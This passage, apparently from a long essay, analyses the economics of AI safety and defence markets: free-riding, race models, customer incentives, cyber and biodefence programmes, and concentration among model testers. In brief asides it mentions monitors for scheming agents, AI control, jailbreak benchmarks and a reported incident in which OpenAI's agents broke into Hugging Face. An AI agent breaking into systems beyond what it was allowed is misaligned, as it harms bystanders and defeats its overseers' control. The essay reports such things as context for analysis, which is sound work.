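The earlier curve shows how much protection is lost. Suppose five firms use the software and each would lose $10 million to the same flaw. Once somebody has spent $216,000, another dollar prevents less than a dollar of loss for any one firm, so spending stops. Together the five have $50 million at stake and should spend $607,000, which would cut the remaining risk from 3.2% to 1.4%. With twenty firms, the right amount rises to $1.3 million, but actual spending stays at $216,000.

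A market may buy even less safety when firms can wait for each other to act. If the firm with the most at stake moves first, it may do nothing and leave the job to a firm that has less at stake and will therefore do less.

In a weakest-link problem, the least careful party's effort determines how well everyone is protected. Refusing to help with biological weapons is close to this, because if five equally capable models are on sale and four of them refuse, a terrorist can use the fifth. If one of the five firms in the earlier example has only $2 million at stake, it spends $41,000, anything the others spend beyond that is wasted, and the risk stays at 7.1%. Adding more firms tends to lower protection, since any newcomer might be the least careful.

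Varian finds no shortfall in the weakest-link case if all the firms are identical, because each firm knows that its own effort is indispensable. However, his calculation includes only the parties that provide the defence. It leaves out the people who would die in a pandemic, so identical developers could all settle on the same inadequate level of care.

When safety depends on the best effort, only the most successful attempt counts. For example, if one laboratory found and published a reliable method for detecting deception in AI models, the failures of nine others wouldn't matter. Without outside intervention, the party with the most to gain relative to its costs makes the attempt and the rest wait. That party spends too little because it ignores what the method is worth to the others.

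A company can partly solve this problem by keeping its method private and selling it to several developers, as Goodfire hopes to do with its tools. But a developer who doesn't buy it stays unprotected, as do the people its models might harm.

Varian also adds an attacker, who chooses his effort in response to the defence. If defending costs the defender little compared with what it would lose, and attacking costs the attacker a lot compared with what he would gain, the attacker gives up and moderate security is enough. If the reverse is true, the defender has to do everything it can and the attacker keeps attacking. The falling price of AI labour could therefore favour either side.

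### When buyers can't see the quality

All these calculations assume that firms know how much protection their money buys. The economist George Akerlof studied markets in which sellers know the quality of the goods and buyers don't, and Anderson explains his argument with used cars. Suppose there are 100 good cars worth $3,000 each and 100 bad ones worth $1,000 each. Buyers who can't tell them apart will pay about $2,000. Nobody will sell a good car at that price, so only bad ones remain on the market. Once buyers notice this, the price drops to $1,000, even though they would have paid $3,000 for a car they knew was good.

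Customers who buy AI guardrails may wait years to learn whether the product stops new or rare attacks. A supplier that spends heavily on research into rare attacks therefore has higher costs but can't easily justify a higher price. It may drop the research or lose business to a rival that did none.

Managers don't always choose the best product even when they can recognise it. Anderson describes them knowingly buying inferior goods from a big-name supplier because nobody will fire them for it if something goes wrong. This habit would help an established security company compete against a better but unknown start-up.

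The blog post *Ruminations on the State of the Security Nation* (Financial Cryptography, 2010) disagrees with Anderson and argues that sellers know as little as buyers, which makes computer security a "Market for Silver Bullets". It discusses research, funded by Microsoft and the security company RSA, in which nearly all companies rated their own security controls as equally effective, however much they spent and however many incidents they had. This is good evidence that buyers don't know what works, but little evidence about what sellers know.

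The disagreement matters because the two problems have different solutions. A seller who knows that its product is good can promise to pay if the product fails, and a seller who knows that its product is bad can't afford to make the same promise. If nobody knows which products are good, any seller who makes that promise is gambling, and researchers first have to find out how to measure quality. AI defence probably has both problems, since a seller can measure how often a monitor catches leaked passwords but not how often it would catch a scheming model.

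Outside testing is the usual remedy when buyers can't judge a product's quality, but it matters who pays the tester. Anderson contrasts the old Orange Book scheme, in which the American government tested products it was going to rely on itself, with the later Common Criteria, in which the seller pays. This let sellers shop around for the laboratory that would ask the fewest questions.

### Racing to be first

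A company that can judge safety perfectly may still cut back on it to save time. In many software markets the first popular product attracts users, the users attract other developers, and switching later is expensive. Anderson thinks this explains the attitude "we'll ship it on Tuesday and get it right by version 3", which he calls perfectly rational. Frontier developers face similar pressure. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* observes that a developer who delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious one.

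*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) presents a simple model of this pressure, in which $n$ teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability drawn at random between 0 and $\mu$, and chooses a safety level $s$ between 0 and 1. A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability $s$ and otherwise causes a disaster.

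The last parameter is enmity, $e$, which measures how much a team minds losing. When $e$ is 0, the team doesn't care who succeeds, and when $e$ is 1, a rival's success is as bad for the team as a disaster. A company that would go bankrupt if a rival won might have high enmity without hating the rival.

In the simplest version, no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount $\varepsilon$, its chance of winning rises by $\varepsilon/\mu$, and winning rather than losing to a rival is worth $se$ to it. But it would have won anyway with probability $1/n$, and in that case it has only added a risk of $\varepsilon$. The team stops cutting when the gain equals the cost:

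$$\frac{se}{\mu}=\frac1n,\qquad\text{so}\qquad s=\frac{\mu}{en},$$

or $s=1$ if the formula gives more than that. The table applies this formula, and those for better-informed teams, to a race in which capability varies as much as safety does ($\mu=1$).

| Race | Teams know nothing | Teams know their own capability | Teams know everyone's capability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
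| 2 teams, enmity 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 5 teams, enmity 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

These are probabilities of disaster. They rise with the number of teams and with the enmity between them. Less obviously, they are lowest when teams know neither their own capability nor their rivals'. A team that knows it is weak will take more risks to catch up, and a leader who sees a rival close behind will take more risks to stay ahead. The danger falls if skill counts for much more than risk-taking (a high $\mu$), because taking risks then gains a team little.

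The model has a single winner and no customers, courts or regulators, so its percentages don't describe the real AI industry. But its prediction about weak teams has some experimental support. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people chose between safe and unsafe development in a simplified race. Players who fell behind turned to the unsafe option.

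A newer model, in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026), estimates how much each part of the problem contributes. Developers in the model choose how much of their computing power to put into making AI more capable. Finishing early gives a developer a better chance of winning a commercial prize, but a catastrophe at any developer destroys the business of all of them. With three developers, each one therefore takes into account only a third of the danger that its own speed adds.

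A developer in this race will accept another month's delay only if the danger avoided, measured as risk added up over time, reaches

$$Nr+\kappa(N-1)\pi .$$

Here $N$ is the number of developers and $r$, 0.25% a month, is the cost of waiting for income. The prize's share of what is at stake is $\pi$, set at half, and $\kappa$, 7.5% a month, measures how much a head start improves the odds of winning the prize. For three developers, the threshold is 8.3%. If one rule bound all of them, nobody could gain a head start and the industry would take the whole danger into account, so the threshold would be only $r$, or 0.25%.

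| Case in Gan's model | Computing used to make AI more capable | Months of development | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|
| One rule for all developers | 0.06% | 69 | 6% |
| Three developers, speed doesn't affect the prize | 0.33% | 55 | 12% |
| Two racing developers | 11% | 28 | 53% |
| Three racing developers | 50% | 18 | 75% |
| Four or five racing developers | 95% | 15 | 81% |

Gan assumes the figures for three racing developers. He takes the 18 months and the 75% from the same AI Futures Project example as before, then chooses $\kappa$ so that the developers in his model match them. He also can't say exactly how much of the danger comes from the prize. Removing the prize closes 91% of the gap between racing and a common rule if it is done first, but only 39% if developers already count all the danger they cause. The model is more useful for showing that the prize and the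 danger developers don't count make each other worse.

Gan considers what would happen if safety research became 25% more productive, as it might if a company sold developers a much better tool. If developers kept working at the same speed, the probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to 63%. But they respond by going faster, so it falls only to 66%. With larger improvements, the extra speed cancels between about a quarter and a third of the gain. The tool is still well worth having, but it reduces the risk less than a test of the tool alone would suggest.

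Economists disagree about whether secrecy makes an AI race safer. Armstrong and colleagues find that knowing more about rivals increases the danger, while Gan cites work by Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh in which hidden capabilities make it harder for two firms to keep to a slower pace. In Gan's own model, the race ends if every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about making AI more capable, because nobody can then get ahead. He concedes that real publication is partial and late, and that foreign rivals can read it too.

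### What customers and reputation can correct

Defenders of markets reply that unsafe products lose customers. The best recent analysis of this idea, *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026), models one AI developer that sells to several competing businesses. In its example, travel agencies use a chatbot that might give customers bad legal advice about cancelling a booking. When it does, the agency loses reputation or is fined. Both the agencies and the developer can spend money to make the chatbot safer.

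Competition makes the agencies spend more on safety than would be best for the industry's profits. An agency with fewer accidents has lower costs, and part of its gain comes from taking business from its rivals. The agencies can also spend more than the amount that would maximise profits and consumers' benefits together. In Tsoy's formula, this happens with three agencies if their services are nearly interchangeable (0.9 on a scale from 0 to 1), or with eight if they are only moderately similar (0.5). But his main measure of consumers' benefits leaves out the harm that accidents do to them, so spending above that amount doesn't mean providing more safety than consumers need.

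The developer's safety work benefits every agency at once, but the developer receives only part of that benefit, through the fees it negotiates. This weakens its incentive, so it may spend too little even though the agencies would collectively be willing to pay for more. Having more customers strengthens the incentive, because the developer can then earn money from all of them for the same improvement.

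Tsoy's model contains no data, and he excludes catastrophic risks. His argument covers harm that the paying business suffers or notices quickly, such as deleted files, leaked account details and embarrassing advice, but not harm to people who didn't buy the product. Where misuse is deliberate, customer demand can even reduce safety, since a fraudster is also a customer and would prefer a model without safeguards.

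A large developer that harms people who pay it nothing can still damage its reputation and lose customers in every part of its business, so it has a reason to prevent such harm. OpenAI made agreements with outside assessors after its agents' security breaches. It may have done so to protect its reputation, but fear of lawsuits or new laws would explain the agreements equally well.

This reply applies to visible harm that the public can trace to a particular company. It is weaker for slow or scattered harm, such as emotional dependence on chatbots, and for harm that people blame on "AI" in general. When people blame "AI" in general, the industry's reputation becomes a shared defence of Varian's total-effort kind, and each developer can rely on the others to behave well.

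Damage to its reputation also can't cost a company more than everything it has, so even the largest developer is judgment-proof (unable to pay for all the harm it might cause). If each life is valued at $10 million, a pandemic that killed 10 million people would do $100 trillion of damage. A company worth $2 trillion could lose at most 2% of that. In the worked example above, the firm counted 1% of the total loss and left the risk ten times higher than it should have been.

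A third reply is that AI has a few very large developers, which bear more of the harm than many small ones would. This reply has some merit. If the five firms that shared the free software merged, the new firm would have the whole $50 million at stake and would choose to spend $607,000 without outside pressure. In Gan's model, two racing developers are considerably safer than three. Armstrong and colleagues also recommend encouraging teams to merge.

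The reply applies to harm that developers would share, such as a scandal that turns the public against the whole industry or a catastrophe that destroys the developers along with everyone else. It doesn't apply to losses that fall only on outsiders, which developers in Gan's model ignore no matter how few developers there are. Even with only two developers, competition in the model leads to a 53% chance of catastrophe, compared with 6% under a common rule.

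Sharing the harm may not deter developers at all. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025), a disaster would hurt every competitor equally, and its size has no effect on when they release their AI. Each developer compares going first with letting a rival go first. If the disaster would be just as bad for it either way, only the prize affects its choice. In Gan's model, the danger does restrain developers somewhat, because each can lower the total risk by slowing down. The number of developers therefore matters less if each believes a careless rival will go ahead anyway.

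## Which AI risks have paying customers?

If companies protect themselves only against losses they would bear, AI defence should sell best where the buyer would also be the victim. The table sorts the main risks by who would suffer and who pays for protection now.

| Risk | Who would suffer | Who could buy protection | What is on sale now | Who pays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data leaks and misbehaving agents in companies | The company and its customers | The company | Guardrails, monitoring, red teaming | The company |
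| Fraud and deepfakes | Individuals, banks, employers | Banks, employers, online platforms | Identity checks, detectors of fake voices and video | Mostly banks and large employers |
| AI-aided cyberattack | The organisation under attack and everyone who relies on it | Any organisation with a network | Automated attack tests, tools that find and repair flaws | Large companies, with subsidies from frontier developers for some others |
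| Engineered pandemics | Everyone | Governments, and DNA manufacturers in part | Threat detection, screening of DNA orders, drugs and vaccines | Governments, donors, and investors who hope for government contracts |
| Loss of control over advanced AI | Possibly everyone | Frontier developers and governments | Outside assessments, interpretability tools, agent monitors | Frontier developers, donors, a few governments |
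| Slow damage to institutions | Citizens, including future ones | Nobody in particular | Fact verification | Some publishers and donors |

Fraud is unusual because the law can move the loss from one party to another. Since October 2024, British banks have had to refund most customers whom criminals trick into sending money, up to £85,000 per claim. These banks therefore gain directly from software that recognises a cloned voice. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) describes a bank that used Claude Mythos Preview to help stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer, after an attacker had taken over a customer's e-mail account and made fake phone calls.

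Protection against the risk in the last row has no natural buyer. A newspaper can pay for software that checks its own articles, but nobody can restore public trust in courts or elections by buying a product.

### Start-ups that attack their own customers

Cyber defence is the most developed of the markets for outward protection. Xbow, whose AI software probes applications for security flaws, raised $120 million in March 2026 at a valuation of more than $1 billion, according to Bloomberg's *AI Security Startup Xbow Now Valued at More Than $1 Billion* (2026). On the same day, RunSybil, which OpenAI's first security hire co-founded, announced $40 million in funding for a similar product. Goldman (2026) reports that RunSybil's investors include a fund run by Anthropic and Menlo Ventures.

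A third start-up, called A, raised $37 million. It breaks into its customers' systems continuously and repairs the weaknesses it finds. According to Fortune (2026), the older alternative was a mock attack that cost about $30,000, took two weeks and produced results that were six months out of date.

This sells because a real break-in would hurt the customer, and because the customer can judge the product better than it can judge most AI defence. If the software gets in, the customer can repeat the attack to confirm that the hole is real. The customer learns much less if the software finds nothing, since a better attacker might still succeed.

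### Project Glasswing

Frontier AI developers also sell cyber defence, and they decide who can use the strongest version. Anthropic judged Claude Mythos Preview too dangerous for general release because attackers, as well as defenders, could use it to find software flaws. In April 2026 the company started Project Glasswing, which gave access to the model to a dozen large organisations, including Apple, Microsoft, JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation, and to more than 40 others that build or maintain critical software.

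Anthropic offered up to $100 million in usage credits, or about $2 million each if the first fifty or so organisations had shared them equally. After that, participants would pay $25 for every million tokens (fragments of words) the model reads and $125 for every million it writes. If we assume that scanning a large program means reading 100 million tokens and writing 10 million, a scan would cost $3,750. A bank could easily afford that, and a small company probably could too, so getting permission to use the model was a bigger obstacle than the price.

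Organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access, according to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026). In June Anthropic added about 150 more in over 15 countries, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) estimates that for most partners a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Choosing customers this way takes account of harm to outsiders, which an ordinary seller would ignore. But Anthropic had admitted about 200 partners, and it thought hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools.

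In October it merged Glasswing with its programme for vetted security professionals, and there are now three levels of access:

- Defense Access covers work such as investigating break-ins and confirming that a flaw is real. Companies, charities, software maintainers and individual researchers can apply, and Anthropic aims to reply within two days.
- Red Team Access adds authorised attacks on the applicant's own or a client's systems. Only organisations can apply, and they need evidence such as professional certificates or a past test report.
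- Specialized Access is for testing power grids, flight systems and the like. Anthropic reviews every applicant with the US government. Existing Glasswing members move to this level automatically.

Anthropic's guide for applicants, *Cyber Verification Program*, restricts all three to paying customers. Individuals must show a government identity document, and organisations must meet security requirements that get stricter at each level. A security firm can use its access to serve clients who would not qualify themselves, but it needs separate approval for each service. For example, a client may receive a finished report or a patch without being able to give the model instructions.

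The access levels differ a lot in practice. Anthropic gave Claude Opus 5.5 ten simulated attacks, with five attempts at each. Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026) reports that the safeguards stopped all 50 attempts at the first prompt for an ordinary user. The model completed four of the 50 with Defense Access and 34 with Red Team Access. A volunteer who maintains an important program can therefore get help checking a flaw but can't have the model attack the program at full strength. This limit is a loss to the volunteer, but it is hard to see how Anthropic could remove it without also helping some criminals.

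Glasswing's partners found at least 129,000 verified flaws in their systems between April and July. CNA's *Anthropic opens its most powerful AI models to more security teams* reports that Anthropic expects the true number to be at least five times higher, because it surveyed only some of the partners. The count comes from Anthropic and its customers, and it does not show how many of the flaws were repaired.

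### Daybreak

OpenAI launched its own programme, Daybreak, in May 2026. CyberScoop's *Daybreak is OpenAI’s answer to the AI arms race in cybersecurity* describes it as more open than Anthropic's, though OpenAI vets users for the more powerful models. By September, OpenAI had approved about 2,000 organisations and workspaces. Daybreak Blue offers OpenAI's ordinary models for common defensive work, and Daybreak Red offers specialised models for more sensitive tasks.

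In September OpenAI also promised $1 billion over six months for defenders with little money. OpenAI's *Daybreak for Frontline Defenders* (2026) gives priority to water and electricity suppliers, state and local governments, small banks, charities and open-source maintainers, starting in the United States. No other offer to small organisations is nearly as large. However, Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the billion is credit for OpenAI's own products. The credit presumably costs OpenAI less than $1 billion, and some recipients will become paying customers when it runs out.

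The United States has about 50,000 community water systems. If they alone shared the whole sum, each would get about $20,000 of credit. That could pay for a lot of scanning, but many small utilities have no staff who could act on the results. OpenAI seems to know this, since it is also paying for training and has begun a pilot with an association that helps local governments and utilities share information about attacks. Six months is probably not long enough to rebuild the defences of an old waterworks.

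### Who repairs free software?

Anyone can use and change open-source software for free, and most commercial programs contain some of it. Much of it depends on volunteers, and its users have the free-rider problem that Varian described. *AI is adding to the review load on open-source projects* (Zorz, 2026) relays a warning that AI coding tools give maintainers more to review while many projects still lack reliable funding.

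AI has made software flaws easy to find, so maintainers now receive far more reports than they can handle. OpenSSL, which encrypts a large part of internet traffic, used to get about nine security reports and enquiries a month and now gets as many as 70. The project received a little over 400 vulnerability reports in a year, of which 43 led to a published flaw, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI is Finding More Vulnerabilities But Open Source Needs More People*. Maintainers had to read the rest too, and proving a flaw harmless can take longer than proving it dangerous. The developers of curl, a tool for transferring data, stopped paying for reports in January and refused all security reports for most of July to rest. Google suspended its rewards for flaws in open-source software from October, according to TechRadar's *In open source cybersecurity, AI is kind of a problem*.

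By May, maintainers had patched 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had reported, while business customers using its scanning product had patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. The comparison is unfair to open-source maintainers, because many of the reports to them were recent and the business figure includes less serious flaws. But Anthropic attributed much of the difference to companies repairing their own code, while open-source repairs usually depend on volunteers.

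Banks are paying for some of the repairs. IBM and its subsidiary Red Hat say they have committed $5 billion and 20,000 engineers to Lightwell, a service that repairs open-source packages for large companies. Its early customers include Bank of America, Goldman Sachs and Visa. Using advanced AI, JPMorganChase and BNY had found more flaws in open-source packages than they could fix, so they asked the security company Chainguard for help. Chainguard then set up Athena, whose members pool the flaws they find. Infosecurity Magazine's *How Coalitions Are Rallying to Secure Open Source for the AI Era* reports that members receive repaired versions privately, before anyone announces the flaws.

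The public can also benefit, because Red Hat coordinates its repairs with the original project, and every user can install a repair that the maintainers accept. But paying members, such as banks, get protection first, and the work starts with the packages they use, which may not include an obscure program that runs in a thousand small clinics.

Donations fill part of the gap, but they are much smaller. Anthropic gave $4 million to open-source security groups in April. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) later announced $35 million more, this time in credits. Several technology companies together gave the Linux Foundation $12.5 million, 0.25% of what IBM says it is investing in Lightwell. Alpha-Omega's *SEIRs* describes the help maintainers most need: grants for security engineers who work inside projects such as Rust, PHP and the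 Linux kernel.

A small trial by GitHub and Microsoft suggests how much human work remains after automated discovery of software flaws. Their system flagged 9,791 possible problems in six open-source projects. Software removed duplicates and sorted the rest, specialists checked what remained, and the maintainers received 99 reports, each with a proposed repair. They had fixed 55 by mid-November, according to Centrum.cz's *Umělá inteligence ohrožuje lidi, na kterých stojí Linux i další klíčový software*. Wolf and Cochran (2026) state the conclusion in their title, *Maintainers don't need more AI bug reports. They need fixes*. The two companies paid for the checking, and it isn't obvious who would pay to do the same for thousands of projects.

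### Biodefence

Biodefence has far fewer customers. Valthos, a New York start-up, builds software to recognise dangerous biological agents quickly and help scientists adapt treatments to them. In October 2025 it announced $30 million in funding from OpenAI's start-up fund and the venture firms Lux Capital and Founders Fund. A month later Red Queen Bio announced $15 million in a round led by OpenAI. Its founders came from Helix Nano, a vaccine developer, and want to use AI and laboratory work to map likely threats and prepare defences in advance. They argue that spending on biodefence should grow in step with AI capabilities.

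OpenAI invested in both companies. A frontier developer has a reason to care about biological attacks that a retailer or an insurer doesn't, because its own models might help someone carry one out. This is a rare case of private money protecting against a danger that falls almost entirely on outsiders. But the money is an investment, so both companies will eventually need customers.

The buyer for most biodefence is a government. A hospital may pay to detect the infections it sees every winter, but it has little reason to pay for a defence against a pathogen that doesn't exist yet. Pharmaceutical companies might use biodefence start-ups' software to design ordinary medicines, which would bring in revenue but might pull the start-ups away from biodefence.

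Older companies that depended on governments as customers have had mixed results. SIGA Technologies has done quite well with a drug against smallpox, a disease whose last natural case was in 1977. It sells nearly all of the drug to governments for their stockpiles. In 2004 the US government ordered 75 million doses of VaxGen's new anthrax vaccine for $877 million. It cancelled the contract two years later after delays, and no other buyer could replace an order of that size.

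Demand also falls sharply between emergencies. Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, took in about $330 million from biosecurity in 2022, mostly from Covid-19 testing, but a little over $50 million in 2024. A start-up that needs to grow every year will struggle in a market like that, however useful its product would be in the next pandemic.

One part of biodefence does have private buyers. Companies that make DNA to order can check whether a customer has asked for part of a dangerous virus. Aclid, a start-up, sells software for this, but it competes with SecureDNA, a non-profit foundation that offers screening for free. Careful screening takes staff time and loses orders, and, much as in Varian's weakest-link problem, a manufacturer gains little from it if a terrorist can go to a rival that doesn't check.

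### Who pays to prevent loss of control?

Frontier developers test their own models but also buy assessments from outside firms such as Apollo, and OpenAI has Goodfire's researchers studying the inner workings of its models. Developers also buy realistic trials of how agents behave when they work unsupervised. For example, Andon Labs ran the experiment in which Claude managed a small shop in Anthropic's office. Andon Labs was in the first cohort at Seldon Lab, the accelerator that Kran co-founded.

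Outside the frontier developers, the closest thing to a customer for protection against loss of control is a business that monitors its AI agents. Apollo's Watcher looks for scheming as well as leaked passwords, so a business that buys it to catch problems such as leaked passwords also gets some protection against loss of control. Governments and donors pay for research. In 2025 the UK AI Security Institute and its partners offered £15 million in grants for work on alignment. Research grants are useful, but they don't give a company a product or customers.

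A bystander can buy very little protection against another company's AI. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, Hugging Face had no say in how OpenAI contained them. It could have bought better cyber defence, which might have kept them out. But nobody sells bystanders protection against an AI that is much more capable than the people defending the network. OpenAI, which had caused the attack, made the larger purchases afterwards.

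### What the investment programmes back

Several programmes look for companies that the ordinary market might miss. Entrepreneur First, a London investor that backs people before they have a company, launched one for "defensive acceleration" in 2024. The idea comes from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, who wants to speed up technologies that favour defenders over attackers, from safer software to early detection of pandemics. Entrepreneur First takes shares in the companies it helps to create, so it has no more reason than any other fund to back a defensive technology with no likely customer.

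Besides the companies that prove where AI runs and protect small businesses, Ralston lists the Safe AI Fund's investments in insurance standards, defence against biological threats, identity checks, fact verification and data-centre security. Most of these, with the clear exception of biological defence, have a buyer with something of its own to protect. A data-centre operator doesn't want thieves to steal a customer's model, and an employer doesn't want to hire an impostor.

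Seldon Lab said the six teams in its second group were working on cyber defence for critical infrastructure, new methods of AI control and cheap ways to observe what AI systems do. AI control means limiting what a system can do so that it can't cause a disaster even if it tries. Some of this work directly targets severe risks. But Seldon advertised its first group partly by its sales to Anthropic and xAI, and a handful of frontier developers can support only a limited number of suppliers. A reader of an essay by BlueDot Impact, a non-profit that trains people to work on AI safety, advised founders to present themselves as security companies, because businesses already fear attacks and budget to prevent them.

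Fundraising follows the same pattern. The cyber start-ups Xbow, RunSybil and A raised a combined $197 million in their latest rounds, more than four times the $45 million raised by the biodefence start-ups Valthos and Red Queen Bio. This comparison covers only five companies and measures investment rather than revenue. Still, a fuller count would probably show the same order, because a cyber start-up can sell to thousands of companies, while a biodefence start-up often has to wait for one government department.

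So revenue does seem to come mainly from protecting buyers against risks they face themselves. The main exceptions are the subsidies from OpenAI and Anthropic, which go partly to organisations chosen because an attack on them would harm others. The two companies decide how much to give away, and both hope to earn money from the same products.

### Do everyday tools carry over to severe risks?

This clustering matters less if products for common problems also work against catastrophic ones. Apart Research argues a version of this in *AI safety needs to scale, and here's how you can do it*, saying that commercial work on safe deployment can build strong security teams that can later take on harder problems. Hobbhahn's argument about agent monitors depends on the same hope.

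BlueDot Impact also argues that once companies can buy a safety product, governments can require them to use it. Its example of a company spreading safety is Volvo, which developed the three-point seat belt and let other manufacturers use the patent. The example is encouraging, but the law was slow to follow. Volvo introduced the belt in 1959, and Britain didn't make drivers wear one until 1983.

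The claim is strongest in cyber defence, because repairing a software flaw stops anyone from exploiting it, whatever their motive. Mythos Preview found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system with a reputation for security, that had gone unnoticed for 27 years and let anyone who could connect to a machine crash it. Once the maintainers repaired it, no teenager, foreign intelligence service or runaway AI agent could use it. Ordinary cyber defence is therefore a partial defence against loss of control, even though hardly anyone buys it for that reason.

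Some biodefence tools used against common diseases also work against new threats, but others don't. Air filters that remove influenza also remove an engineered virus, and a laboratory that routinely sequences sewage samples might detect a new pathogen. A vaccine, however, usually works against only one disease. Monitors for AI agents fall between these cases because they offer some protection against a scheming agent but may miss it.

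Even when a tool sold for everyday problems also works against larger risks, customers may buy too little of it or install it in too few places. An office that buys air filters to reduce sick leave will stop when another filter costs more than the sick days it saves, which is probably long before the building is ready for a severe pandemic. Software that finds flaws for JPMorganChase would work just as well for a rural water company, but the bank has engineers to repair what it finds, while the water company may have one technician who also reads the meters.

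## Who holds the power in this market?

JPMorganChase can choose among dozens of security suppliers, and a supplier that loses the bank's business can look for another bank. A firm that tests unreleased frontier models has perhaps half a dozen possible customers worldwide, and each customer decides whether the firm gets access to its models.

### A few buyers who also control the product

Economists often measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of a market and adding up the squares:

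$$H=\sum_i s_i^2 .$$

American competition authorities call a market highly concentrated when $H$ is above 1,800. They normally apply the measure to sellers, but it works for buyers too. If four frontier developers each bought a quarter of all pre-release testing, $H$ would be 4 × 25², or 2,500. If a thousand businesses bought equal amounts of guardrails, $H$ would be 10.

This affects the price first. A tester with four equal customers loses a quarter of its income when one leaves. The customer still has other testers and can do some of the work itself in the meantime, so it won't pay much more than the work would cost in-house. Globes' *Israel’s Irregular at center of tech giants’ hacking storm* (2026) reports that AI companies would need hundreds more security staff without the test environment built by Irregular, which measures how well models can carry out cyberattacks. If the true number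 is 200 people at $500,000 each, the saving is $100 million a year. Sequoia Capital, an investor in Irregular, put the firm's revenue in 2025 only in the "millions". Even if revenue has since grown several times over, the customers would keep most of that saving. The gap between the saving and the revenue probably exists partly because customers bargain well and partly because the saving is smaller than Globes suggests.

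The contracts also favour the buyer. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) includes excerpts from its agreements with outside testers. Testers can use their work for research and publication, but only non-commercially and only after OpenAI approves the text in writing. Confidential information includes the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. A tester who discovers something about an unreleased model therefore can't easily sell the finding to anyone else, so OpenAI's fee has to cover the whole cost of the work. Newcomers also can't find out what established testers charge or what access they get. OpenAI does offer to pay all its testers, in money or in credits for using its models, and never makes payment depend on the results.

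Control of access matters more than any of these terms. By default, OpenAI gives testers models that are public or ready for release. It provides deeper access, such as a model without its usual refusals, when it thinks the evaluation needs it. Even with deeper access, most outside testers cannot do some of the work. When OpenAI estimated how dangerous malicious users could make its freely downloadable gpt-oss models, it asked outsiders to review its methods rather than repeat the experiments, because few organisations other than large developers have the equipment and expertise.

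METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack shows how much outside investigators depend on the developer's goodwill. METR first spent two days on OpenAI's premises. OpenAI then invited it back twice, the second time to study a fuller set of records after METR had pointed out gaps (METR, 2026). METR appreciated the extra access and thought it made the report much better, but OpenAI could have refused it. Government institutes are in a similar position, since OpenAI describes its work with the American and British ones as voluntary.

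New firms find it hard to enter this market because developers hesitate to show unreleased models to strangers, and a firm can't prove that it tests such models well until a developer shows it one. Firms that already have access gain an advantage. OpenAI cited Irregular, then called Pattern Labs, in the documents accompanying several models, and Sequoia Capital says that Anthropic and the British government both use Irregular's framework for judging cyber risks. The next developer looking for a tester will naturally consider Irregular first.

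Buyers don't hold all the power, though. A developer that wants a credible outside test within days has few firms to choose from, and replacing an experienced one could delay a release.

### Large security firms buy the specialists

Enterprise protection has thousands of customers, so no single one has this kind of power, but the sellers are consolidating. Since 2024, large security and networking companies have bought many of the start-ups that specialised in protecting AI systems, and OpenAI has bought one too. F5 announced the price it paid for CalypsoAI. The other prices come from press reports and are less certain.

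| Specialist | Buyer | Announced | Price | What became of its work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robust Intelligence | Cisco | August 2024 | about $400 million | Became the basis of Cisco's AI Defense product |
| Protect AI | Palo Alto Networks | April 2025 | $650 million to $700 million | Went into Prisma AIRS, a security platform for AI |
| Prompt Security | SentinelOne | August 2025 | about $250 million | Joined SentinelOne's main platform |
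| CalypsoAI | F5 | September 2025 | $180 million | F5 sells its guardrails and automated red teaming |
| Lakera | Check Point | September 2025 | about $300 million | Became Check Point's research centre for AI security |
| Pangea | CrowdStrike | September 2025 | about $260 million | Went into CrowdStrike's product for monitoring AI use |
| Promptfoo | OpenAI | March 2026 | undisclosed | Joined OpenAI's platform for business agents, with the free version to continue |

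The six deals with a reported price add up to about $2 billion. The buyers already have thousands of customers and a sales team that visits them every year, which a start-up lacks. Suppose a retailer pays a security company $1 million a year and can add a guardrail for another $50,000. A start-up with a somewhat better guardrail at the same price must also persuade the retailer to vet a new supplier, sign another contract and train its staff on another system. Many retailers won't bother, so the start-up is often better off selling itself to the security company.

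Some specialists have stayed independent. HiddenLayer, which protects AI systems while they are running, raised $100 million in September 2026 (Arghire, 2026, *HiddenLayer Raises $100 Million for AI Runtime Security*). Alice and Gray Swan are independent too, but larger technology companies own part of both. SentinelOne, a shareholder in Alice, also bought Prompt Security, so it now has a stake in two suppliers of similar tools.

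The acquired teams have kept doing research. Soon after Cisco bought Robust Intelligence, its researchers published a test in which DeepSeek's R1 model failed to block any of 50 harmful requests. Lakera had collected attacks through a popular online game in which players trick a chatbot into revealing a password. A month after Check Point announced the purchase of Lakera, the company released a public benchmark with the UK AI Security Institute. Both contributions are useful and available to competitors, but they concern jailbreaks and hijacked agents, which corporate customers worry about. A team inside Cisco or Check Point has no obvious reason to spend three years studying whether a model would deceive its own developer, though few of these start-ups were doing that before the sale either.

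Sales like these reward early investors, as a sale of Goodfire would have, so more people will found and fund such firms. But the sales may also leave fewer companies each year for customers who want protection from a firm with no other interest in their network.

### Developers on both sides of the counter

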